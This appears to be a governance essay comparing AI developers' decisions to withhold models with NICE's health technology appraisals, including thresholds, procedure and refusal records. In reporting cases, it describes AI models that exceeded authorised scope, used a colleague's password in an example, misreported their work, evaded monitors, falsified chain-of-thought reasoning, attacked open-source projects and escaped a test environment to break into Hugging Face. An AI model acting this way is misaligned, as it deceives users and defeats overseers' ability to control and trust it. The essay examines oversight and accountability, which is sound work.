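# Recording decisions not to deploy an AI capability: lessons from health technology appraisal

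## What a decision not to deploy is, and what health technology appraisal does

A non-deployment decision is a decision to withhold, restrict, delay or withdraw an artificial intelligence (AI) system or one of its capabilities. Either the developer or the deployer (the hospital, agency or firm that would use the system) may make it. For example, Ha (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because, the company said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

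Health systems face similar decisions about drugs, tests and devices, and several countries have public bodies that specialise in them. In health technology appraisal, such a body judges whether a health system should use and pay for a technology. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England, and Scotland, Australia and Canada have their own bodies. Under its appraisal manual (NICE, 2022, last updated March 2026), NICE publishes the final guidance, the evidence submissions, an external group's assessment of that evidence, and its replies to comments, with confidential material removed. It does this whether or not it recommends the technology. AI developers and deployers seldom publish anything comparable when they decide against a system.

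### The forms a decision can take

Research on decisions not to deploy AI is new. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes non-development, where an organisation chooses not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, where it chooses to stop building or using one. Non-deployment overlaps with both, but it concerns whether a system is made available. The system may exist, work well and stay in use somewhere. Non-deployment takes six forms.

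- In a refusal, the developer decides not to release a system, or the deployer decides not to adopt it.
- A delay puts the release back, until a date or until the system meets some condition.
- Under restricted release, only selected users get the system, or they get it only for selected uses or with some functions removed.
- Sometimes a product loses one capability and otherwise carries on. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, took facial analysis out of its algorithm.
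- Withdrawal comes after release. Stanford University withdrew its language model Alpaca in this way.
- A product may also drop quietly out of sight. Work stops, and nobody writes down a decision.

These forms overlap, and an announced withdrawal may hold in only one city or for only a few years. Chappidi and Singh searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for responses such as suspension, withdrawal or cancellation. They found 143 entries but discarded 52, some because AI was not really involved and others because the owner had only updated the system or had brought it back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video-surveillance programme called Safe City but years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

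A repository that depends on press coverage and other public reports will contain few quiet drops. In 85% of the 91 remaining cases, the system had been deployed before its owner abandoned it. Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed practitioners. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned. Most respondents reported no set process for deciding. The sample was small and recruited through professional networks, so it cannot show how common quiet drops are, but the reasons differed greatly from those in the public cases. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 public cases but only 3 of the 17 from the survey. Trouble during development, such as poor data, weak performance or no way to measure the target, played a part in 14 of the 17. People who know about non-deployment only from the news will probably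 overestimate how often ethical concerns are the deciding reason.

### Withheld from the public, in use at the company

General release means making a system available to any customer or member of the public who accepts the terms. Internal use means use by the developer's staff and automated processes, whether or not outsiders have access. A decision against general release need not affect internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic also reported an average fourfold productivity increase among staff who used the preview version.

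Earlier writers reserved the term "internal deployment" for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues drop that condition, which would exclude models that the developer sells to customers but also uses to write its code, generate its training data or evaluate its next model.

This matters most when a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous. The company may still use the model to work on the infrastructure that produces later models, and Charnock and colleagues warn that if it were compromised, or pursued goals its makers did not intend, it could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison its successors' training data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a slower effect, in which internal systems that speed up a company's research help determine what it can sell later, and when. Outsiders know little about this internal use. *AI Behind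 Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, acknowledged a significant information gap about how companies arrange it, and a year later Charnock and colleagues still found no standard procedure for reporting it. If a company says only that it has "withheld" a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it is using the model internally.

### The regulator's question and the appraisal body's question

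A new medicine usually has to satisfy two public bodies. A regulator decides whether a company may sell it, based on whether the benefits to patients outweigh the risks. An appraisal body then assesses whether a particular health system should adopt it in place of existing care.

Regulators and appraisal bodies ask different questions and so need different evidence, as *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* (Ofori-Asenso, Hallgreen and De Bruin, 2020) explains. Regulators put most weight on tightly controlled trials, often against a placebo, and look at effects over the length of the trial. They may accept a surrogate outcome, which is a laboratory measure, such as cholesterol level, that stands in for the heart attacks doctors want to prevent. Appraisal bodies want a comparison with the usual treatment, outcomes such as survival and quality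 of life, and a time horizon long enough to capture all the risks and benefits, which can be a lifetime.

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Vreman, Naci and colleagues, 2020) compares all the unresolved doubts in regulators' and appraisal bodies' published reviews of 33 drugs. Both kinds of reviewer had assessed each drug in the United States and in Europe, usually on the same clinical evidence. Regulators raised doubts about safety for 94% of the drugs in the United States and 85% in Europe, compared with 59% and 53% for appraisal bodies. Appraisal bodies raised doubts about how the drug compared with relevant alternatives for 100% of the drugs in the United States and 88% in Europe, compared with about 12% and 32% for regulators. The sample is small and leans towards high-profile drugs, but differences this large are unlikely to result from how the drugs were selected.

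So a product can pass one review and fail the other without either body having made a mistake. NICE recommended 56% of all the new medicines that the European Medicines Agency approved between March 2000 and March 2018, according to Ofori-Asenso and colleagues. NICE gives a figure of 91% in a 2026 Q&A, but that is a share of only the treatments it evaluates.

In December 2025, the UK's medicines regulator approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, as safe and effective for preventing HIV (Collins, 2026, *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*). In draft guidance of 9 September 2026, NICE acknowledged that the injection reduces the risk of HIV more than preventive pills do, but judged it a poor use of NHS money (Bone, 2026, *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*). The NHS already offers those pills, and offers some people a different injection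 every two months. According to Hits Radio's *Spending watchdog recommends against rolling out HIV prevention jab on the NHS*, NICE put the cost-effectiveness estimates above its acceptable range and was unsure how well the trial participants reflected the UK population. Collins considers the evidence gaps tangential and attributes the rejection to the price.

When an AI developer holds back a model because it might help attackers, the decision resembles a regulator's decision about whether a product is too dangerous to put on the market. A hospital considering an AI tool for reading scans also has to do what health technology appraisal does, and compare the tool with the way it already reads scans.

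### QALYs, cost-effectiveness ratios and thresholds

An appraisal body that must compare a cancer drug with an insulin pump needs a common unit of benefit. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is equal to one year of life in full health. Its Q&A explains that patients fill in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula then converts the answers into a single number, the utility value, using the general public's judgements of how good or bad different states of health would be. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0. Multiplying the utility value by the number of years lived gives the number of QALYs.

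Suppose that people with some chronic illness live ten years on the standard treatment at a utility of 0.70. That makes 7 QALYs. On a new drug they live the same ten years at 0.75, which makes 7.5, and the drug costs the NHS £20,000 more per patient over that time. (Real appraisals also discount future costs and benefits.) The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

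£20,000 ÷ 0.5 = £40,000 per QALY gained

The cost-effectiveness threshold is the highest ratio that an appraisal body will normally accept. NICE uses a range, which the government raised to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY in 2026. The imaginary drug, at £40,000 per QALY, is above that range. If its maker cut the price enough to reduce the extra cost to £15,000, the ratio would drop to £30,000, which is within the range.

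Whether a cost-effectiveness estimate falls inside or outside the range of £25,000 to £35,000 does not automatically decide the outcome. Below £25,000, NICE's committees normally go by the estimate and whether the technology is an acceptable use of NHS resources, and they must explain a refusal by pointing to implausible inputs or uncertain results. Within the range, they must explicitly address how certain the estimate is, what benefits it leaves out and how the technology affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, they need an increasingly strong case to recommend a technology. Treatments for very rare diseases have a separate, far higher threshold.

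NICE uses a threshold because the NHS has a fixed budget, so money for a new drug comes out of care for someone else. It calculates the net health benefit of a technology as the QALYs the technology adds minus the QALYs the same money would produce elsewhere. If £25,000 buys one QALY elsewhere, the £20,000 drug adds 0.5 QALYs per patient and displaces 0.8, a net loss of 0.3. If a QALY elsewhere costs £35,000, the net loss is about 0.07. With the price cut, the drug produces a net loss of 0.1 on the first assumption and a net gain of about 0.07 on the second, so the committee must use its judgement when a ratio falls inside the range.

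A general-purpose AI model has no agreed unit of this kind, and nobody can add up its benefits to programmers and its uses to intruders on one scale. But people deciding whether to deploy a model can still answer in words two questions that the calculation in health appraisal depends on: what the system would replace, and who gives something up under each choice.

### Why a refusal needs a record

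People who lose out because of a decision often don't know it. In June 2025 NICE published final draft guidance against donanemab and lecanemab, two drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Its committee concluded that the benefits in trials were small and that paying for the drugs could displace other essential treatments and services. Had NICE recommended the drugs, nobody could have named the patients who lost those services as a result. In medicine, the people who lose out from a refusal are easier to identify, provided the refusal is public. In late October, for example, when the lenacapavir injection was still unavailable for HIV prevention, National AIDS Trust's *Lenacapavir could be a game-changer for HIV prevention* (2026) announced a letter from the charity and 18 other HIV organisations to NICE, the NHS and the manufacturer. With an AI system, the people who lose out from deployment and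 those who lose out from a refusal may both be unaware of it. A patient whom a shelved diagnostic tool would have helped, for instance, has no reason to know that the tool existed.

Evidence also goes out of date. NICE leaves old guidance unchanged if the evidence, the usual course of care and the costs are still similar to those it originally considered, which nobody can check unless someone recorded the original ones. A detailed record also makes it easier to reconsider specific parts of a decision. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs* (2026) reported that, after the makers of the two Alzheimer's drugs appealed, the committee met in July 2026 to reconsider the utility values for carers and the cost of giving the infusions. Neither side could have isolated those two points if NICE had explained its decision in one sentence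 about value for money.

Staff also take the reasons with them when they leave. Many of the practitioners whom Chappidi and Singh surveyed expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". Such conditions may exist only in the respondents' memories. A partial account can also mislead a later team. Critics had objected that Alpaca produced misinformation, but in the public statement Stanford's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. A team with only that statement might conclude that cheaper computing would remove the obstacle. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations set out the conditions for revisiting an abandoned system and keep them up to date.

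The practice of appraisal bodies is worth studying for these reasons, but one major difference is that they judge other people's products, while AI developers judge their own. In a NICE appraisal, the company submits evidence, an external group examines it, an independent committee decides, and a disappointed company has the motive and the right to appeal. A developer that withholds its own model supplies the evidence, examines it and makes the decision itself. It has a financial stake in the decision, and no opposing party is ready to argue that the refusal was wrong or that the stated reason was incomplete. A hospital that turns down a vendor's AI tool is much closer to NICE's position, because the vendor will want to know why.

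## What AI developers have published when they withheld a model

An outsider who wants to understand a decision to withhold an AI model, or to argue with it, needs the answers to eight questions:

1. What did the developer withhold, and from whom?
2. Who decided?
3. Which rule did they apply?
4. What evidence did they rely on?
5. Which alternatives did they compare?
6. Did internal use go on?
7. What would change the decision?
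8. When will the developer review it?

Four recent decisions allow a comparison. All four are OpenAI's, so they are better evidence about that company than about the industry.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and to Codex, its programming tool, in October 2026. The model was meant to improve on GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September, mainly in handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The public first learned that OpenAI had scrapped the launch from the Wall Street Journal, which reported it on 28 September. OpenAI confirmed the report later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

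According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model did not reliably stay within what the user had authorised or report what it had done. Ray similarly reports that Jain told the media the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond the original request without checking back for further directions.

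Each fault makes the other worse. Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) to repair a program. The agent lacks access to a file it needs, so it finds a colleague's password, opens the file and reports only that the program now works. The user is satisfied and has no reason to investigate.

The faults may also be hard to separate from the model's main selling point. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when blocked will finish more tasks, but it will probably also get round more of the restrictions people set on purpose.

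Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but according to Kanchwala, the Journal did not say which ones. OpenAI appears not to have published the scores or any document about the cancellation, and the public learned its reasons from remarks to journalists.

The names of the tests would be useful even without the scores, because different tests of the same model can give conflicting results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day of the cancellation, as Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive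 software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. GPT-6.1 Astra was judged against this model, so an outsider cannot tell from "worse than its predecessor" how bad the newer model was.

It is also unclear which person or committee made the final decision, although Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome.

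Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but apparently did not name a document that sets the bar. OpenAI has a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, which ties the company's precautions to the risks a model presents (Fortune, 2026). But assessments under the framework concern dangerous capabilities. For the GPT-6.2 models, they covered biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Exceeding instructions and misreporting are faults of conduct, which OpenAI covers in a separate part of its system cards (its published reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards). The cancellation may therefore have rested on a standard that OpenAI has not published.

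It is also unclear from OpenAI's public explanation whether the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from its own staff. In its September overview, OpenAI said that it had introduced an evaluation of alignment (how far a model does what its developers and users intend) that could block Astra and similar models from internal use. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed that evaluation, staff should not have been using it either. If it passed, OpenAI considered the model safe enough for its staff but not for its customers.

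### A released model gets a system card

OpenAI published far more about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra than about GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it withheld. The overview for GPT-6 Astra includes unfavourable results, such as evidence that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 October OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, a released sibling, with sections on respecting warnings and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. Both documents cover the kinds of behaviour that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

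These system cards are on a website described as a collection for "deployed AI systems", which may fully explain why it has none for cancelled products. Developers write system cards for customers who can use the product, and a cancelled product has no customers. Writing a card also takes time that the safety team could spend on the next model. NICE, by contrast, publishes its evidence whether or not it recommends a drug.

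Outsiders could use a cancelled model's results to judge its successor. According to the system card highlights that Mowshowitz lists, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Jain had given poor reporting as a reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model's fault may be much milder, or OpenAI may have changed its mind about how much the fault matters. The cancelled model's scores would help show which explanation is right.

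### Delayed or scrapped

News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) stated that the company would not release the model, and The Irish Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Beaumont wrote for the Associated Press that OpenAI was delaying the release. The headline of Hale (2026), *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, suggested a cancellation, but the summary said that GPT-6.1 "likely faces delays".

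The disagreement probably arose from the way companies build models. A developer first trains a base model, at great expense, and then trains it further to produce one or more finished products. Jackson reports that OpenAI said it would keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety failings. OpenAI therefore scrapped one version, and anyone waiting for a better Astra faced a delay.

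That leaves open where the faults came from. If they arose in the base model, its successors may inherit them, but if they arose in the later training, OpenAI can avoid them by redoing that training differently on the same base model. A good record would include which explanation the company believed, because that affects what evidence it should require before releasing the next version.

### How outside experts reacted

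In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but asked for "a way to determine how these decisions were made" and for independent oversight. Barez added that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Barez also warned that a better score does not prove that a problem has been fixed, because a developer can train a model to do well on the tests that exposed it without removing the cause. The developer should therefore show that the improvement holds on other tests. Requiring that evidence before reversing a decision like this one would be sensible, but OpenAI has not said whether it does so.

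Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought the decision to withhold it was clearly right, but said that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The public evidence therefore cannot confirm what the brake comparison assumes. Baronchelli's research also suggests that two published scores would not have been enough, because testers cannot always predict how interacting agents will behave from tests of each agent alone.

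Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules and thought that companies' talk of slowing down changed little. Jackson makes the fullest case for taking the decision away from the company. Jackson argues that a developer earns more with the best model on the market, that some users had already promised to move to Anthropic, and that a less careful competitor could take advantage of any delay. Jackson also thinks OpenAI's record is a reason not to rely on its word, because its agents got into Australian government medical data and the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks.

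Jackson expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt, but doubted that it was one. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and OpenAI was about to hold its annual conference for software developers. These are reasonable grounds for believing the company, but they are indirect, and test results would be better evidence.

### Two delays and a model without a name

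OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra itself. On 7 August 2026 the company said that its internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level, as OpenAI later described it, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company still planned to release the model eventually. OpenAI released it on 3 September, with the overview and a full system card.

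In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reproduces the social media post in which chief executive Sam Altman announced the delay. Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and did not yet know how long this would take. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that he also urged caution because nobody can take the weights back once they are out, a concern that does not apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI released two open-weight models, under the name gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025.

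The remaining model was one of two OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not released or publicly named the remaining model and has since deactivated it, according to Fortune, presumably because of the break-in. Without a name, outsiders cannot look up what the model could do or recognise a later model built from it.

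### The answers side by side

The table sets out what OpenAI's statements and the press coverage reveal about each decision.

| Question | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Open-weight model, July 2025 | Unnamed model, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was withheld, and from whom? | A new top model, from users of ChatGPT and Codex | A new top model, from the public, for about four weeks | A downloadable model, from everyone, for about three and a half weeks | An unreleased model, apparently from everyone |
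| Who decided? | Unclear; Jain explained it | Unclear; the company told Axios | Unclear; Altman announced it | Unclear |
| Under which rule? | A "bar" with no published definition | The Critical cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework | Unclear | Unclear |
| On what evidence? | Worse than GPT-6 Astra on two unnamed tests | Internal tests that could not rule out a critical capability | Tests still to be done | Presumably the Hugging Face break-in |
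| Which alternatives? | Only a comparison with GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Did internal use go on? | Unclear; work on the base model continues | In part | Unclear | Apparently not |
| What would change the decision? | Progress on the failings, but only for later versions | More testing and tighter security | Completion of the tests and the review | Unclear |
| When is the review? | No known date | No known date | No known date | No known date |

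OpenAI explained the August delay best, largely because it already had a written rule. The Preparedness Framework defines a critical cyber capability, so when the company said it could not rule one out, readers could look up what that meant and which precautions should follow. For GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain had no such definition to cite and had to describe the problem to reporters in a few sentences.

The row on alternatives is the emptiest apart from the one on review dates, and in a health appraisal that would be a serious gap. OpenAI had options between a full launch and no launch. It could have released GPT-6.1 Astra without access to outside tools, made it ask permission before every action beyond the user's own files, or given it to a few customers who agreed to close monitoring. The company may have considered all of these and had good reasons to reject them, but it does not appear to have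 published any reasons.

Both delays ended within four weeks, so the lack of a review date was fairly harmless. The documents published with each release filled in much of what the first announcement had left out. A cancelled model has no release documents, so unless the developer publishes a record when it cancels, the public account stays as incomplete as it was when the delay was announced.

### Earlier decisions about voices and faces

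Developers withheld capabilities well before the current generation of models. The best-known example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019, but several companies also held back tools that copy voices or recognise faces.

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company gave it to a small group of partners and said it would decide about a wider release after small-scale tests and public discussion. It also disclosed that it already used the same technology to produce the preset voices in ChatGPT. A year later, OpenAI had not made Voice Engine generally available or published a decision.

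Microsoft called its 2024 speech model VALL-E 2 purely a research project and said it had no plans to put the model into a product. The company sold a different voice-copying service, but only to approved customers and only with the speaker's recorded consent. In 2023 Meta published a paper and audio samples for its speech model Voicebox but withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse. Later that year it put demonstrations of a successor, Audiobox, on the web.

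Google announced in December 2018 that it would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition interface to its cloud customers until it had worked through important technology and policy questions. In 2019 it introduced a much narrower service that recognises celebrities in films and other professional video, and limited it to approved media companies.

In three of these four cases, the company offered something related in a more limited form, while the original decision stayed in place or lapsed without an announcement. Google set a condition for revisiting its decision, but it did not list the questions it had to answer or say who would judge whether it had answered them. As a result, nobody outside Google could have said in 2019, or could say now, whether the condition had been met.

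### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026 some people at OpenAI and Anthropic were asking whether to stop releasing their strongest models. Axios reported on the debate on 24 November, and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) summarised the story. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their internal models, which had advanced faster than researchers expected in mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research itself. Some staff also felt that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

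One of their worries concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. Researchers told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false version for the monitors to read. The summary does not say how many employees spoke or how often the models did this. But the claim is consistent with OpenAI's earlier published finding that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

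An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The News International quotes no reply from OpenAI, but six days earlier OpenAI had set out its position in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sealed environments and release to customers. At that stage, OpenAI tests a model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.

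The events of the summer support Anthropic's point. The unnamed model that helped to break into Hugging Face had never been on sale, and withholding it did not protect Hugging Face. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it and protects them from its mistakes. It does much less to stop a model from acting without authorisation, because the developer's own staff and automated processes may still use it every day.

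A company could sell products for science or office work that use a powerful model without giving customers its full abilities, or it could admit only selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Either way, outsiders would at least know that the model exists. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because a newspaper learned that OpenAI had cancelled its scheduled launch. If a developer never plans to launch its strongest model, outsiders may hear about it only if the company chooses to describe its internal use.

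## How an appraisal body reaches and publishes a negative recommendation

Before NICE refuses a medicine, it usually publishes the question it set out to answer, the company's case, an outside critique of that case and a draft of the refusal. *Developing the guidance*, a chapter of NICE's appraisal manual, contains most of the rules for this. The steps below apply to a single new medicine.

### From scope to final guidance

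The first document is the scope, which defines the question the appraisal will answer. It lists the patients concerned, the existing treatments to be used as comparators, the outcomes that matter and the kinds of cost to include. The comparators include every treatment in established NHS use that might be relevant, because a new drug can look impressive next to a weak alternative. NICE publishes a draft scope, normally allows 28 days for comments from the company, patient groups and professional bodies, and publishes the final version when the appraisal starts. If OpenAI had written a scope for GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have had to list the alternatives to a full launch before it saw the test results.

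The company then has 56 days to submit its evidence on NICE's template, along with a working economic model whose code NICE can inspect. Its medical director signs a statement that the company has disclosed all relevant trial data, including data that associated companies hold abroad. The company marks anything confidential and gives the reasons on a checklist. If the checklist is missing, NICE treats nothing in the document as confidential. The company can keep price discounts and some unpublished clinical data confidential, but not a study's methods, criticism of the study, or assumptions that rest on opinion.

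Next, an external assessment group checks the submission. It can question the company, change the model and rerun it. The company may point out factual errors in the group's report but has no control over its conclusions. Other manufacturers' discounts are often secret, even from the company, so the group calculates the results at real NHS prices in a confidential appendix. NICE sends the committee papers, including the submission and the group's report, to the participating organisations and puts them online within seven days, with the confidential passages blacked out.

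The committee usually meets by video, and anyone can register to watch. After declaring their interests, members question the company, the assessment group and the clinical and patient experts, then discuss the evidence. The company's representatives then leave, and the members go into private session to consider confidential figures and agree a recommendation. Committees normally decide by consensus, but the minutes record any vote. NICE publishes unconfirmed minutes within 28 days.

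If the committee simply approves the medicine, NICE normally goes straight to final draft guidance. If the committee refuses it, restricts it to research or narrows its use against the company's and experts' wishes, NICE first publishes draft guidance and invites comments for 28 days. The draft contains the committee's reasoning, its preferred assumptions and, where appropriate, the highest cost per QALY it would accept. NICE asks whether the committee has taken account of all the evidence, whether its summaries are reasonable, whether the recommendations are sound and whether it has missed any equality issues. The company can also respond with a lower price. If the new estimate of cost per QALY falls below the published maximum, the committee's chair may decide that a second meeting is unnecessary.

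The committee meets again, considers the comments in public and settles its final recommendation. NICE publishes the final draft guidance with its replies to the comments, and eligible organisations can then appeal. NICE then publishes the final guidance, with a version for patients.

This process takes time. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), a trade body, collects companies' reports on their completed appraisals. Its *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) covers 112 appraisals, and in 27 of them the final guidance was more than six months late. A developer that has to decide this week whether to launch a model cannot follow NICE's timetable, but it could still write down the question and the alternatives before deciding.

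### The possible outcomes and how often they occur

In 2025 NICE changed the wording of its recommendations. The table gives the new wording alongside the circumstances in which NICE uses each outcome.

| Outcome | When NICE uses it | Wording since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | The evidence fully supports use | "can be used" |
| Recommended in specific circumstances ("optimised") | The evidence supports use only for some patients or settings | "can be used as an option" |
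| Managed access (medicines only) | The medicine could plausibly be cost-effective, and data to settle the doubts should arrive within five years | "can be used during the managed access period" |
| Use while evidence is generated (devices, diagnostics and digital products only) | The product is promising but the evidence is missing or uncertain | "can be used during the evidence generation period" |
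| Only in research | The evidence is missing or weak, and a study is worth doing | "more research is needed" |
| Not recommended | The evidence does not support use, and more evidence is unlikely to help | "should not be used" |
| Terminated appraisal | NICE has no adequate submission to judge | "unable to make a recommendation" |

NICE's new wording for a refusal, "should not be used", is plain but could mislead. It sounds like a safety warning, yet NICE also applies it to medicines that work well but cost too much. If an AI developer announced only that a model "should not be used", readers would not know whether the reason was safety or something else, so a record needs to state the type of reason as well as the decision.

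In ABPI's sample, NICE fully recommended 79 of the 112 medicines (71%), recommended 17 for narrower use (15%), put six into managed access (5%) and refused nine (8%). One appraisal was terminated. The sample covers about 54% of the appraisals NICE completed between August 2022 and May 2025. ABPI found it broadly representative, except that some companies probably reported a narrower recommendation as a full one, and ABPI had only just begun to collect data on terminations, which it put at about a fifth of NICE's work.

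The official figures agree with that estimate. In the written parliamentary answer *Drugs and Medical Treatments*, health minister Ahmed (2026) gave NICE's count of 82 terminated appraisals between 2019 and 2024, or 19% of the total, up from 26, or 7%, in the previous five years. The increase came after NICE committed in 2019 to appraising all new active substances and significant new uses, which brought in products that companies might otherwise never have submitted. Yearly figures in another of Ahmed's answers peaked at about 23% in 2022/23 and fell to about 18% in 2024/25.

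NICE's approval rate looks much lower when terminations are counted. Excluding the one termination, 102 of the 111 medicines in ABPI's sample (92%) got some kind of positive recommendation, close to NICE's own figure of 91%. If 19 of every 100 appraisals end in termination and the other 81 divide as in ABPI's sample, about 74 end in a positive recommendation and six or seven in a refusal. This calculation is rough because the two sources cover different periods. But terminations clearly outnumber refusals, so when a medicine fails to get through NICE's process, there is usually no committee reasoning to read.

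### Why NICE keeps terminations apart from refusals

A refusal means that a committee examined the evidence and found the case for a medicine inadequate, whereas when an appraisal is terminated, nobody knows what a committee would have found. If NICE listed terminated appraisals as refusals, readers would assume the medicines had failed an assessment. If it published nothing, doctors and hospital managers might wait for guidance that would never come. NICE therefore publishes a notice saying that it cannot make a recommendation. It agrees the wording with the company and adds an explanation to help NHS organisations decide locally.

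A typical notice, from November 2025, concerns the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan (Enhertu) for patients who have already had at least two hormone treatments. NICE reported that Daiichi Sankyo, one of the two companies behind the drug, did not intend to submit evidence and considered the drug unlikely to be cost-effective "at this time". According to the overview of the decision, NICE will review it if the company decides to make a submission. NHS staff can therefore learn from a few sentences who stopped the appraisal, why, and what would restart it.

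However, they learn almost nothing about the drug. A company that expects a refusal can avoid a published critique by never submitting, and Ahmed lists an uncompetitive price, supply problems and incomplete evidence among the reasons for withdrawal. The category's name is also somewhat misleading, since NICE may use the termination process when a company's estimated cost per QALY is very high. For devices, diagnostics and digital products, which would include most hospital AI tools, NICE relies less on the maker's cooperation. The assessment group reviews the evidence itself, and a product does not automatically drop out if its maker fails to answer NICE's questions.

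AI developers could publish short notices of the same kind. A company that stops work on an announced model could say that it has stopped, that it has reached no conclusion about the model's safety, and whether it might resume. The notice would take an hour to write, and outsiders would no longer have to guess whether the company's silence meant a delay, a failed test or a change of commercial plans.

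### Inside one refusal

In July 2024 NICE refused trastuzumab deruxtecan for a different group of patients, those who had advanced breast cancer with low levels of a protein called HER2 and had already been through chemotherapy. The refusal, published as *Trastuzumab deruxtecan for treating HER2-low metastatic or unresectable breast cancer after chemotherapy* (2024), is 27 pages long.

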